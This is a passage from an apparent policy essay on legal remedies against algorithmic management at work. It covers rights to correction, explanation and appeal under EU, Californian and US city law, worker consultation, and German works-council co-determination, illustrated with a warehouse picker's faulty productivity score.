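Perhaps the scanner credited some of the picker's items to a colleague, and she actually handled 104 an hour. Article 16 of the GDPR entitles her to have the figure corrected, but the employer may not have to withdraw the warning. Adams-Prassl and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that the courts have interpreted data protection law as excluding any right to have such a decision reversed. The picker might end up with a correct figure in her file next to a warning that contradicts it.

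The Oxford proposal would therefore let her have the decision recomputed from the corrected data, but the result may not be better. If her true rate was 93, she still missed the target, and the warning stands despite the employer's mistake.

In the conveyor case, the figure of 82 items an hour is accurate, and repeating the calculation would produce the same warning. The program divides her items by the length of her shift, including the time the belt was stopped. If the belt stopped for 12 minutes in every hour, she handled 82 items in 48 minutes, or 102.5 an hour, which is above the target. A warehouse that records stoppages could treat them as missing data and recompute her score. If the program cannot account for stoppages, its method is invalid for anyone who works at an unreliable belt.

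The proposal would let the picker challenge the warning on that ground too. According to Adams-Prassl and colleagues, existing law does not appear to give people a right to a valid decision-making process, although research has found that flawed systems are common, especially in hiring. Their extreme example is a program that picks candidates at random while its vendor claims that it finds the best ones. Its decisions would be worthless even if all the data on an applicant were correct.

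A finding that the method is invalid has the widest effect, because it casts doubt on every other warning based on the same score. It is also the hardest for one worker to obtain. A maintenance record is enough to prove that a conveyor broke down, but an applicant would need results for hundreds of people to prove that a hiring score does not predict performance, and the reviewer may not have them either. A duty to use only valid systems would shift some of this work to employers.

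Adams-Prassl and colleagues also see individual rights as a check on flaws that many systems share. If different employers' software is biased against the same group, a member of that group may be rejected again and again. These rights would let her contest each rejection, but she would have to win every challenge.

### Review under the Platform Work Directive

Article 11 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive, "Human review", contains a similar procedure. The deadline for member states to implement the directive in national law has only just passed, so the article has almost no track record.

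Suppose again that the picker gets her shifts through a staffing app, and a supervisor suspends her account because of her score. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, even if she doesn't ask for them. The same duty applies if it closes her account, refuses to pay her for work, changes her contractual status or makes another decision that affects the essential aspects of the relationship. For less serious decisions, she can request an explanation, which may be oral. The platform must also give her access to a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons with her.

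She or her representative can then request a review. The platform has two weeks to send a written reply that is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. As under Article 10, it must also take steps to prevent it from happening again.

The platform's deadline for correcting an unlawful decision can pass before its reply to a request for review is due. It must reply within two weeks of the picker's request, but must correct the decision within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". If she asks for a review ten days after her suspension, the correction is due on day 14 and the reply on day 24. A court could take "the decision" to mean the outcome of the review, but the same sentence uses the word for the decision that infringed her rights. The additional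 duty to correct an unlawful decision "without delay" may be more useful than the fixed deadline.

Article 11 is also narrower than the Oxford proposal because it requires correction only when a decision infringes the worker's rights. The proposal covers any decision based on erroneous facts or reasons. A suspension caused by false data will often breach her contract or data protection law, but she may have to work out which right the platform infringed. A score that is accurate but measures her work poorly is harder to describe as an infringement.

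The article requires the contact person to have training and authority but sets no requirements for the reviewer, so a platform could ask the supervisor who suspended the picker to review the case. The picker would not have to accept the answer as final, because Article 18 of the directive separately guarantees access to impartial dispute resolution.

Article 11 excludes "business users", which an earlier EU regulation defines as traders who offer goods or services to consumers through online intermediaries. A self-employed plumber who finds customers through an app could fall into this group, and would have to rely on that regulation's complaint rules instead. The article also leaves national disciplinary and dismissal procedures as they are, so a platform employee may have two procedures to follow at once.

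### Explanations for everyone else

Outside platform work, the main source of a right to an explanation is the GDPR, and the leading case is C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk. According to the judgment, published in full on the free legal database BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

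In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR's right of access, in Article 15, includes a genuine right to an explanation of a fully automated decision. That largely settled a long dispute among lawyers. The court reasoned that people can't contest a decision under Article 22 if they don't understand the reasons for it.

The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

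Explanations of that last kind vary only the data that the program uses, so the picker would learn nothing from them about the conveyor. She would learn more if she were told that the program divides her items by the whole length of her shift, including stoppages.

The court also ruled that a company cannot simply refuse to explain a decision in order to protect trade secrets or other people's data. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The ruling does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied people access where it would reveal a trade secret. An employer therefore could not refuse an explanation just by citing its vendor's confidentiality clause.

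For most workers, the limitation to fully automated decisions matters more than trade secrets. If the manager had a real influence on the warning, the picker has no right under this ruling to an explanation of the logic, though she can still demand the data the employer holds on her, which should include the score. *SCHUFA*, the earlier judgment on credit scores, helps her only if the score itself counts as the decision.

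The case also took longer than most workers would spend contesting a warning. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company owed the customer more information. The authority in charge of enforcing that ruling then decided that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. The Court of Justice answered the resulting questions more than five years after the first ruling, and the case still had to go back to Vienna.

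Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap for decisions that a human makes with a machine's help. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, the person affected can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most kinds of high-risk system, including those used in employment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

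Adams-Prassl's 2026 policy brief nevertheless states that the Act gives individuals no meaningful rights. This is slightly too harsh, because under Article 86 the picker could find out how much her score contributed to a manager's decision, if the software meets the Act's definition of AI. But the article gives her no right to discuss the decision, have someone review it or get it corrected, so she would need another law for that.

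### An appeal instead of an opt-out in California

Under California's privacy regulations, a business that uses automated technology for a significant decision must generally let people opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision, as the National Law Review explains. The business must tell people in advance which of the two it offers. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) made the regulations effective from January 2026. Employers who already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to issue the advance notices, according to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*.

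Employers will probably prefer appeals to opt-outs. A company that lets software decide which of 500 employees to promote would need to keep a second procedure ready for anyone who opted out, but with appeals it would hear only from people who were passed over and are willing to complain.

For employees, the choice between opting out and appealing is less one-sided. Someone who opts out gets a different procedure from the start and does not have to persuade a reviewer that the first result was wrong. But they must guess in advance whether a manager would treat them better than the software, whereas with an appeal they can see the result before deciding whether to contest it.

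The regulations require neither an opt-out nor an appeal for many everyday decisions. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* lists separate exceptions for hiring, the assignment of work and pay, if the technology works for the business's purpose. A supermarket whose software cuts a cashier's hours might therefore owe her neither. Decisions with enough human involvement also fall outside these rules. Since the No Robo Bosses Act will deal with discipline and dismissal, promotion may be the main employment decision for which the choice between an opt-out and an appeal still matters.

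### What happened to drivers who appealed

The best evidence on appeals comes from ride-hailing in the United States. In 2021 Seattle became the first American city to let drivers take a deactivation to arbitration, where someone outside the company could decide the case. Drivers Union ran a centre that represented them. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) evaluated the first 19 months using about 1,400 deactivation cases, a survey of 134 drivers and focus groups with 16.

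About 80 per cent of the drivers whom the centre helped got their accounts back, according to The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*. The median suspension among them was 111 days. A driver who earns $800 a week would lose about $12,700 over that period, so getting the account back undoes only part of the harm. *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps union organisers estimate such losses for each driver.

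Washington extended appeal rights to the whole state in 2022. *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, from the state's labour department (L&I), explains that drivers can appeal if a company blocks them for at least three consecutive days. The company must tell them the reason, the policy they violated, how long the deactivation will last and how to reach the resource centre. Washington L&I's *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* describes the process under a state-approved agreement that covers an estimated 35,000 Uber drivers. Uber and the centre first have 30 days to settle a case informally. A third party can then decide whether Uber had just cause for the deactivation.

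But Washington's procedure excludes cases in which the company alleges discrimination, harassment, assault or deliberate fraud. The company's allegation can therefore prevent a driver from appealing, even if the driver disputes it. The Uber drivers who won in Amsterdam had lost their accounts over suspected fraud, so they might have had no appeal under this procedure.

Under Seattle's newer ordinance for app-based workers, in force since 2025, workers challenge a deactivation with the company itself. Companies must give notice before most deactivations and show workers the records behind them. Until the end of May 2027, the city enforces only certain procedural requirements, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. The city can check whether a company has an appeals process, but not whether the company was right to deactivate someone.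 From June 2027, it can also require a fair investigation, a proportionate penalty and proof that a violation more likely than not occurred, according to the Office's *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?*

In New York City, the companies' own staff have handled many of the appeals. Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports that Lyft conducts the whole process online and assigns an appeal to another member of the safety team that made the original decision. Since June 2025, Uber has used its app to notify drivers of complaints and has given them seven days to respond on a form. Campaigners doubt that drivers always reach a person who can help. The Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI*, based on a survey of 727 deactivated US drivers, calls Uber's process "chatbot hell".

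The results that different groups report for New York are almost exact opposites:

| | Cases | Reinstated | Which drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, July 2021 to January 2023 | About 1,400 studied | About 80% | Those whom the union's centre helped |
| New York, appeals to Uber | 154 | 5% | Respondents to a survey by the Taxi Workers Alliance |
| New York, appeals to Lyft | 86 | 2% | Respondents to the same survey |
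| New York, 2024 | More than 4,000 reinstated | 90% | Those whose cases the Independent Drivers Guild opened |

Both New York figures could be roughly correct. Drivers who have their accounts back have less reason to answer a survey about unfair deactivation. The guild says many drivers lose access because of a late vehicle inspection or missing paperwork and regain it once they fix the problem. Reinstatement in those cases does not mean the company made a mistake. Uber also said the guild's total might include old cases. Both groups had an interest in the result, since the alliance was campaigning for a new law against unfair deactivation and the guild, which has received funding from Uber, opposed it.

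Even a careful study of appeals cannot show how many deactivations are wrong. A platform might suspend 1,000 drivers, 300 of them wrongly. If 60 of those 300 appeal, along with 15 drivers who deserved their suspension, and every review reaches the right result, 60 of the 75 appeals succeed. That is 80 per cent, as in Seattle, although only 30 per cent of the suspensions were wrong. The Seattle figure also does not by itself show how much the union's help achieved, because drivers who sought help may have had stronger cases than those who did not.

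The New York dispute also shows that protecting passengers can limit the explanations drivers receive. Uber gives drivers only general information about a complaint so that they cannot identify the passenger, and Lyft argues that victims should not have to testify against their driver. These concerns are serious, but withholding details makes false accusations hard to rebut. One driver said in the survey that a passenger who had vomited in his car accused him of sexual harassment after he stopped and asked her to throw up outside. To defend himself, he would at least need to know which trip the complaint was about. A reviewer could hear the driver and passenger separately and watch any dashcam footage without revealing the passenger's name.

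New York's new law would give drivers more protection against deactivation. It is due to take effect on 28 July 2026, according to Documented's *City Council Passes New Taxi Worker, Security Worker, and Street Vendor Safeguards* (2026). Companies would need just cause, a genuine economic reason or a legal obligation to deactivate a driver, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024). They would normally have to give advance notice, but not in cases of fraud, account sharing or alleged egregious misconduct. Drivers could appeal to a city agency or go to court, so the company's decision would not be final. Uber and Lyft sued in June 2026 to block the law.

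### How many mistakes appeals can correct

A common objection to individual rights is that they leave the work of challenging decisions to the people already harmed. If 20 per cent of the 300 wrongly suspended drivers on the imaginary platform appeal, and 60 per cent of their appeals succeed, the platform corrects 36 suspensions and 264 stand. The table shows the results for other rates.

| Wrongly suspended drivers who get a review | Reviews that succeed | Suspensions corrected | Suspensions that stand |
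|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 36 | 264 |
| 20% | 100% | 60 | 240 |
| 60% | 60% | 108 | 192 |
| 100% | 60% | 180 | 120 |

Perfect reviewers would correct only 24 more suspensions as long as so few drivers appeal. Tripling the number of appeals would correct 72 more, even if the reviewers were no better. Lawmakers may achieve more by making it easy to appeal than by perfecting the review, at least where most people currently don't appeal.

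These rates are invented, but there are good reasons to expect few appeals. In an Asian Law Caucus survey of Californian drivers, 40 per cent of those deactivated by Uber and 16 per cent of those deactivated by Lyft said the company had not told them enough about how to appeal. Language is another obstacle. Drivers Union reported in The Stand's *UW study* (2023) that 83 per cent of the drivers surveyed in Seattle did not speak English as their first language. Eighty per cent said they could reach a helpful person at the union's centre, but only 23 per cent of those strongly agreed that they could resolve an unjust deactivation with Uber and Lyft. Drivers Union argued in a report to the city that "rights alone have little impact without a support system". The union has an interest in saying this because it runs that support system, but the claim is consistent with the arithmetic.

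The objection is strongest for small losses. A driver who has lost her entire income has good reason to appeal. A cashier who loses one Saturday shift will probably not spend an evening on a complaint, and may not want to annoy her manager. Her losses may add up over a year even though no single decision is worth contesting.

Checking every case in advance spares workers the effort of appealing. If managers reviewed all 1,000 suspensions beforehand and caught only 41 per cent of the mistakes, as in the earlier calculation for dismissals, they would prevent about 123 wrongful suspensions, more than three times as many as the appeals correct. Appeals require fewer reviews because workers select the cases. There is a good case for having both advance reviews and appeals for suspensions and dismissals.

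### What a successful appeal can reveal about the system

Appeals can also help workers who never appeal. If the picker shows that the program ignores stoppages, the warehouse learns that the program may also have misjudged others who work at an unreliable belt. Adams-Prassl and colleagues make this point about their own proposal, under which a challenge to one warning could reveal that a whole system is unlawful.

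Suppose 200 of the 300 wrongful suspensions happened because the platform's software mistakes a lost GPS signal for fraud. At the original rates, 40 of these 200 drivers appeal and 24 succeed, so two thirds of the 36 successful appeals involve this fault. If the platform then repairs the software and reopens the other 176 cases, it will have corrected 212 suspensions instead of 36, leaving 88 in place.

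Seattle offers an example of learning from many cases. According to Drivers Union, the university study found that drivers of colour were more likely than white drivers to lose their accounts over resolvable problems, and more likely to get them back with the union's help. Schwartz said the findings raised questions about the outside firms that Uber and Lyft use for background checks and driving records.

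But companies do not necessarily learn from appeals. If a reviewer restores an account as a gesture of goodwill and does not record what went wrong, there is nothing to analyse. Adams-Prassl and colleagues warn that an employer may settle with individual workers to avoid dealing with the underlying problem. This is one reason they also want representatives to be able to bring collective complaints. Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive requires a platform to prevent similar decisions in future, but does not expressly require it to look for people whom the same fault has already harmed. The other 176 drivers could therefore remain suspended after the fault is repaired.

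Appeals also reveal only the faults that workers can notice and are allowed to contest. A driver knows when her account is blocked, but not when a program offers her slightly worse trips than it offers her colleagues. In Washington, the faulty GPS software might go unnoticed because drivers whom a company accuses of deliberate fraud cannot use the state's appeal procedure.

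## Worker involvement in the design and introduction of systems

The warehouse picker's trouble began with a formula that divides the items she handles by the length of her shift, including the time when her conveyor stands still. Somebody accepted this formula before the program had scored anyone. Any picker could have told them then that the belts break down, and a correction might have taken an afternoon. Once the program is running, each person it harms has to appeal, unless the warehouse corrects the formula after the first appeal.

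How much influence humans before the loop have over such choices depends heavily on the law. The AI Act only requires employers to tell workers and their representatives that a system will be introduced, whereas a German works council can block monitoring software until it reaches an agreement with the employer or a conciliation board decides. The Oxford group proposes a right to be consulted, which would give workers more influence than the AI Act does but less than a German works council has. Critics doubt that this is enough.

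### Choices made before a system runs

Before the warehouse switches the program on, someone has to decide

- what the score is for: planning staff numbers, finding faulty equipment or disciplining people;
- which data go into it, for instance whether it takes account of stoppages or of how heavy the items are;
- what the target is, and whether it is the same at every station;
- how long someone may stay below the target before the program issues a warning, and whether warnings count towards dismissal;
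- which other monitoring features to use, such as location tracking, and who may see the results.

The period over which the program measures people can matter as much as the target. For example, suppose a picker averages 104 items an hour over the year, against a target of 100, and her weekly average varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 items. If the weeks are independent and normally distributed, she falls below 100 in about 16 per cent of them. A program that issues a warning for every week below target would give her seven or eight warnings in 48 working weeks. If it used four-week averages instead, good and bad weeks would partly cancel out, the standard deviation would fall to 2, and she would get one warning every three or four years.

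In a warehouse with 2,000 such pickers, weekly checks would produce about 15,000 warnings a year, too many for any management team to investigate properly, while four-weekly checks would produce about 550. The checking interval therefore also affects whether human review can work later.

Most firms buy their software from a vendor, but they still decide how to use it. Adams-Prassl and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's collaboration program Teams. Microsoft could hardly consult every employee in every workplace that uses Teams, but an employer that installs it has to decide which productivity monitoring features to activate and how to use the results, and it can consult its own staff about those decisions.

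One such tool is Microsoft Viva, which works inside Teams and Outlook and emails employees insights into their own work. Microsoft describes it as "privacy-protected", and the emails are marked as private to the recipient. Yet a manager could ask an employee to forward the email, or perhaps read it directly, since it arrives in a work account. Where the law does not require notice, managers could use the insights to judge employees' performance without telling them, leaving employees no chance to contest misleading ones. An agreement between the employer and staff could prohibit this, though someone would still have to check that managers complied.

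Changing a system's settings cannot fix every problem. If the warehouse's program cannot read the conveyor records, for example, the pickers' representatives need to know that before the warehouse signs the contract. The Oxford group's proposal therefore covers procurement as well as configuration.

The group also argues that employers save money by finding problems early, because it takes time to investigate and repair a system already in use. Introducing a system can also put workers at risk. Adams-Prassl and colleagues cite a 2021 industry survey in which 88 per cent of 1,250 American employers had dismissed workers after introducing monitoring software. The figure does not show how many people lost their jobs, or whether the software was the reason.

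### Whether a system can do what it is for

Representatives can achieve more in a consultation if the employer also has to meet a legal standard. Under the Oxford group's second proposal, an employer could introduce and operate algorithmic management only if the system was able to achieve its purpose proportionately.

"Capable" means that the system must work. Adams-Prassl and colleagues expect software that evaluates job candidates from 30 seconds of video to fail this test. Whether a system works can depend on its purpose. The picker's score may be a good measure of how many items leave each station, but it doesn't measure how hard she works where the belts are unreliable. An employer who never specified the purpose could defend the score by choosing any purpose it serves.

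"Proportionate" means that the employer must use the least intrusive method that works, and that the aim must justify the risks to workers' rights. If daily totals are enough to plan staff numbers, a warehouse employer has no good reason to log every pause to the second.

The proposal also limits the legal grounds on which an employer may use algorithmic management. The system must be strictly necessary for the employment contract or for entering into one, or necessary to meet a legal obligation or protect someone's vital interests. The employer cannot rely on consent or on its "legitimate interest", a ground that the GDPR accepts for much ordinary data processing. Adams-Prassl and colleagues exclude legitimate interest because almost every system serves one, even if it is only running the business smoothly.

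Requiring strict necessity may go too far. Supermarkets wrote rotas by hand for decades, so scheduling software is hardly necessary, even where staff prefer it. If courts interpret "necessary" more loosely to avoid banning such software, employers will regain much of the freedom that the list was meant to take away. The test of whether a system works seems more useful. A representative can do little with an employer's assurance that it has an interest in efficiency, but can ask for the results of a trial and see, for example, that it did not include a station with a faulty belt.

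### Information and consultation

Article 26(7) of the AI Act gives workers the least involvement. Before using a high-risk AI system at work, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it, but does not have to ask for their opinion. The paragraph does not by itself require the employer to explain how the system calculates a score, so the pickers could be told that the program exists but not how its formula works.

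Representatives in Spain are entitled to know more. The 2021 "Rider Law", best known for its rules on the employment status of delivery riders, also amended the general Workers' Statute. Employers must tell works councils about the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect decisions on working conditions or on getting and keeping a job. This duty applies to conventional employers as well as delivery platforms, although Adams-Prassl in one place describes it as a duty on platforms. A Spanish representative should therefore be able to find out that the program counts stoppages as working time. The duty to inform does not oblige the employer to change the formula, but the same statute lets works councils give an opinion before an employer introduces a system for organising and controlling work.

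Under Directive 2002/14, the EU's general law on informing and consulting employees, consultation also lets representatives meet the employer, give an opinion and get a reasoned reply. The directive already covers decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation or contracts. But the warehouse operator could argue that a new scoring program is not a substantial change, because pickers will still pick orders.

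The Oxford group would close this gap by adding a point (d) to Article 4(2) of the directive. The new point would cover decisions to develop, procure, configure and deploy algorithmic management, and later changes that affect working conditions or can be expected to affect them. If the warehouse raised the target from 100 items to 105, it would have to consult again.

The directive requires consultation "with a view to reaching an agreement" only for decisions under the existing point (c), on work organisation and contracts. Unless lawmakers extended that requirement to the proposed point (d), an employer would have to listen and reply but would not have to seek a compromise.

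Article 13 of the Platform Work Directive similarly requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to lead to the introduction of automated monitoring or decision-making systems, or to substantial changes in their use. This is narrower than the Oxford proposal, because a small increase in a target might not count as substantial. However, the article provides more expert help than the proposal does. Representatives may choose an expert if they need one to examine the matter, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable fees.

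Article 13 of the directive applies to platform workers who are employees. The rule that a human must decide on suspensions also covers the genuinely self-employed, but their representatives have no equivalent right to be consulted before a platform introduces software that recommends suspensions.

A right to consultation can delay the introduction of a system, but it does not include a veto, so the employer can go ahead once the consultation is over. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend AI tools it was already piloting because it had not finished consulting its works council. In countries where courts impose only a fine, an employer may choose to pay it rather than wait.

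### Collective bargaining

A union that negotiates over software can get binding limits, because the employer wants something in return, such as a pay deal or no strike. For example, the Teamsters union's contract with the American parcel company UPS bars it from dismissing a driver based solely on GPS data, except for dishonesty. A similar clause would have protected the picker from being dismissed based on her score alone.

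A union's power to delay a system depends on national law and on its contract. In the United States, an employer with a recognised union must generally bargain over new surveillance that could lead to discipline. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer may usually put its last offer into effect. The union can then strike, unless it has agreed not to while the contract runs, but few unions would strike over how a program counts stoppages. They are more likely to include the matter in a wider negotiation, where they may give it up in exchange for higher pay.

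Bargaining and consultation can overlap. According to Adams-Prassl's brief, Australia requires every enterprise agreement to include a clause on consulting employees' representatives about major changes likely to affect staff significantly. Unions can negotiate for more, but employers must at least consult.

### German co-determination

German law gives works councils more power over monitoring technology than any of these rules do. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, employers need the works council's agreement to introduce and use technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any device that can monitor people, whatever the employer intends, and the Federal Labour Court has applied it even to spreadsheets. The rule also covers Teams and would cover the picker's program.

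Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), an overview for employers, explains that the employer and the works council must agree before the employer uses such a system. If the employer goes ahead without an agreement, the works council can ask a court for an injunction. If the two sides cannot agree, the matter goes to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and an impartial chair. The board's decision replaces the missing agreement.

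The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for heads of human resources, describes this as "a veto, not just a voice". That description holds only until the board decides, because the works council cannot block a system the board has approved. The council's main advantage is that the employer needs a result and has to offer something to get one quickly.

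Pickers' representatives could use this to demand that the program allow for stoppages, that managers see only team averages, or that nobody use the score for discipline. Representatives at the supermarket would also have a say on the rota itself, because a separate rule in section 87 covers when working hours start and end and how the employer spreads them over the week.

Representatives who do not understand a system cannot negotiate well over it. Since 2021, German law has presumed that a works council needs an expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer bears the reasonable costs. The works council and the employer still have to agree on the expert and the fee.

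| | Employer's duty | Can representatives delay a system? | Can they block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Tell representatives and affected workers before use | No | No |
| Spain's duty to inform | Explain the parameters, rules and instructions | Not under this duty alone | No |
| Directive 2002/14; Platform Work Directive, Article 13 | Inform, hear views and reply with reasons | Until consultation ends, if courts enforce it | No |
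| Collective bargaining | Negotiate where law or a contract requires it | During talks or by striking | Only as far as the contract forbids it |
| German co-determination | Reach agreement | Until agreement or a board's decision | Only if the board sides with them |

### Evidence from three German factories and BT

The OECD paper *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports the most direct test of consultation, a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms. The workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected both productivity, the firm's concern, and job quality, the workers' concern. Workers, managers and works council representatives held consultations on how to design the technology. They agreed on a design that they thought would preserve the firm's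 productivity gains and make the jobs better.

The experiment shows that a trade-off between productivity and job quality is not inevitable, and that the people affected can find a way to avoid it. Its method could also be useful outside the laboratory. For example, a warehouse could let pickers try two versions of the program before either affected anyone's record, and they would probably notice the problem with the conveyor on the first day.

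But a design that participants consider productive may disappoint in daily use. Three firms from one sector in one country are also a small basis for general conclusions, and Milanez calls for studies with more participants, sectors and countries. Managers in Germany know that their works council could delay a real system, which gives them a reason to take its views seriously even in a simulation. The experiment therefore cannot show whether managers who were free to ignore the representatives would have agreed to the same design.

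One example from real operations is BT's successful program for assigning repair jobs, which its mobile engineers helped to design. Adams-Prassl's brief takes the case from a 2019 article by Wang, Skeete and Owusu. Nobody designed a version without the engineers for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much their involvement contributed to the success. BT also needs its engineers to use their judgement when a repair turns out to be more complicated than expected, so ignoring them when designing the program would have cost the company money. A warehouse that can easily replace its pickers has less reason to involve them in design.

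The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* (2023) also found that consultation was associated with better outcomes for workers, based on surveys of employers and workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. This may simply be because good employers are more likely both to consult workers and to treat them well. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a research project on German works councils, describes the role of worker voice in the introduction of AI as "largely unstudied".

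Works councils with the same legal rights can still differ in influence. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares how works councils at three German information and communications technology companies tried to shape the adoption and use of AI tools, and examines what conditions workers need to succeed. Because German law applies to all three, any difference in how far the works councils get must have another cause, such as their expertise or their relationship with management.

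Deutsche Telekom, a German telecommunications company, has an unusually developed system for involving workers in decisions about technology. Since 2016, its management and group works council have concluded several agreements on digital technologies, including AI. They also wrote a manifesto on AI and a digital roadmap, and created a more flexible type of agreement for IT systems. A large company with a strong works council has the resources to do this, but a firm with 60 employees, whose representatives do the job alongside their normal work, probably does not.

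### Whether consultation is enough

Zoe Adams and Johanna Wenckebach, in *Collective regulation of algorithmic management* (2023), argue for extensive co-determination rights and suggest improvements to the Oxford blueprint. As Adams-Prassl summarises it in the brief, their argument starts from the power that algorithmic management gives employers. An employer that has more power than its staff and can ignore what they say may treat consultation as a formality. Aloisi and De Stefano likewise want workers to take part in negotiations before the employer has made its choices.

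The disagreement is smaller than it looks and mainly concerns workers in countries without co-determination, who would get only consultation under the Oxford group's proposal. The group calls consultation a minimum and would extend co-determination to algorithmic management wherever national law already provides for it. *Open letter*, which Aloisi signed with Adams-Prassl, Abraha and colleagues, also called for an EU directive with information and consultation rights.

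Whether the minimum is enough depends on what the workers ask for. Suppose a warehouse expects its program to raise output by 10 per cent. The pickers ask it to credit stoppages, which would not reduce output and would stop the warehouse from dismissing good people. They also ask for a lower target, so that they can sustain the pace for years, and this would reduce the gain to 6 per cent. Consultation might well win the credit for stoppages, since the employer loses nothing by agreeing and perhaps did not know about the problem. It is much less likely to win the lower target, because the employer understands the request and has a reason to refuse it, so the pickers would need some way to make refusing worse for the employer than agreeing.

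The OECD experiment supports the optimistic half of this example. It found designs that were good for both sides, which consultation is well suited to finding. It provides little evidence about conflicts in which one side must give something up. Such conflicts are common in algorithmic management, where targets and working hours are often the main issue.

Workers sometimes have bargaining power that does not come from law. Krzywdzinski (2024), in *Between control and participation*, studied an algorithmic management system that at first looked like a tool of total surveillance but depended on the knowledge of various people, especially the workers, to be effective. Workers could use that knowledge to negotiate, both in formal talks and by quietly supporting or undermining new ways of working. For example, pickers have bargaining power if a warehouse depends on them to record why a belt stopped,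 but they lose it once a sensor records the stoppages automatically.

Adams and Wenckebach themselves doubt that law imposed from above is enough. A right to block a system helps little if worker representatives are afraid to use it or do not notice what the system does.

### Delay and cost

Employers worry about how long it takes to reach agreement. The CHRO Association's *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) points out that AI agreements, unlike those for older business software, have no established templates, and that works councils often lack technical expertise. It also warns employers that the wording of one agreement will come up again in the next negotiation.

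Gebr. Eickhoff, a German machine manufacturer and iron foundry, signed a framework agreement on AI in December 2025, about 12 months after its works council first met the advisers who supported the process. RUB/IGM's *Finalisation of the framework works agreement on AI at Gebr. Eickhoff* (2026), an announcement by those advisers, calls the process successful. The CHRO Association expects companies to replace specific AI tools within 18 months. If every tool required a year of talks, an employer would spend two thirds of each tool's useful life negotiating.

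A framework agreement avoids this by setting rules for types of use instead of for each product. The association recommends this approach to employers. It also partly suits works councils, because a rule that no manager may use individual scores for discipline can remain in force when the warehouse changes vendors. But a framework written before anyone has seen the new program is unlikely to cover specifics such as conveyor belts, so representatives still need to check each system's settings.

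Such agreements remain rare but are spreading quickly. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, a discussion paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, found specialised AI agreements in 4 of 385 German companies (about 1 per cent) in 2024 and in 31 of 440 (about 7 per cent) a year later. According to heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, all the companies had more than 50 employees, and in over 230 cases the researchers interviewed both management and the head of the works council. Many other companies had general agreements on IT systems, which may also cover AI.

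The economist Gabriel Burdin and co-authors found that European establishments with employee representation made more use of digital monitoring than those without it. Many countries give employees a right to representation only above a certain firm size, so the researchers compared establishments just above and just below such thresholds. These should otherwise be similar, which means a sudden difference between them is probably due to representation. The result suggests that representation does not mainly slow employers down, because firms with representatives would then be expected to use less monitoring technology.

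This is good evidence against the claim that representatives keep technology out, at least in firms near the threshold. They may still delay it, since a firm that adopts a system a year late still counts as a user. It is also unclear whether the finding is good for workers. They may accept monitoring more readily when someone they elected has negotiated its limits, or representatives may agree to monitoring that their colleagues would rather avoid. Burdin and co-authors also found that digital monitoring was associated with more innovation in how firms work, particularly where employees had representatives and often had to solve unfamiliar problems.

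Employers may have their own reasons to involve staff, as almost two thirds of firms in the OECD's survey of managers said they involved them. Surveyed firms that did not use algorithmic management gave cost as their main reason, with staff resistance second in every country except the United States. The CHRO Association tells its members to involve works councils early, because works councils that help to introduce AI report higher acceptance and smoother workflows.

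At the picker's warehouse, a few weeks of talks have to be weighed against 15,000 warnings a year. Employers have a better case against negotiating each minor update separately. A law could let them make urgent or trivial changes first and consult afterwards, as long as no one loses pay or gets a warning in the meantime.

### Workplaces without representatives

Many workers have no representatives for their employer to consult. Even in Germany, fewer than a tenth of eligible establishments have a works council, although these are mostly large and employ around two fifths of the workforce. Countries may also exempt small employers from Directive 2002/14 by applying it only to companies with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20.

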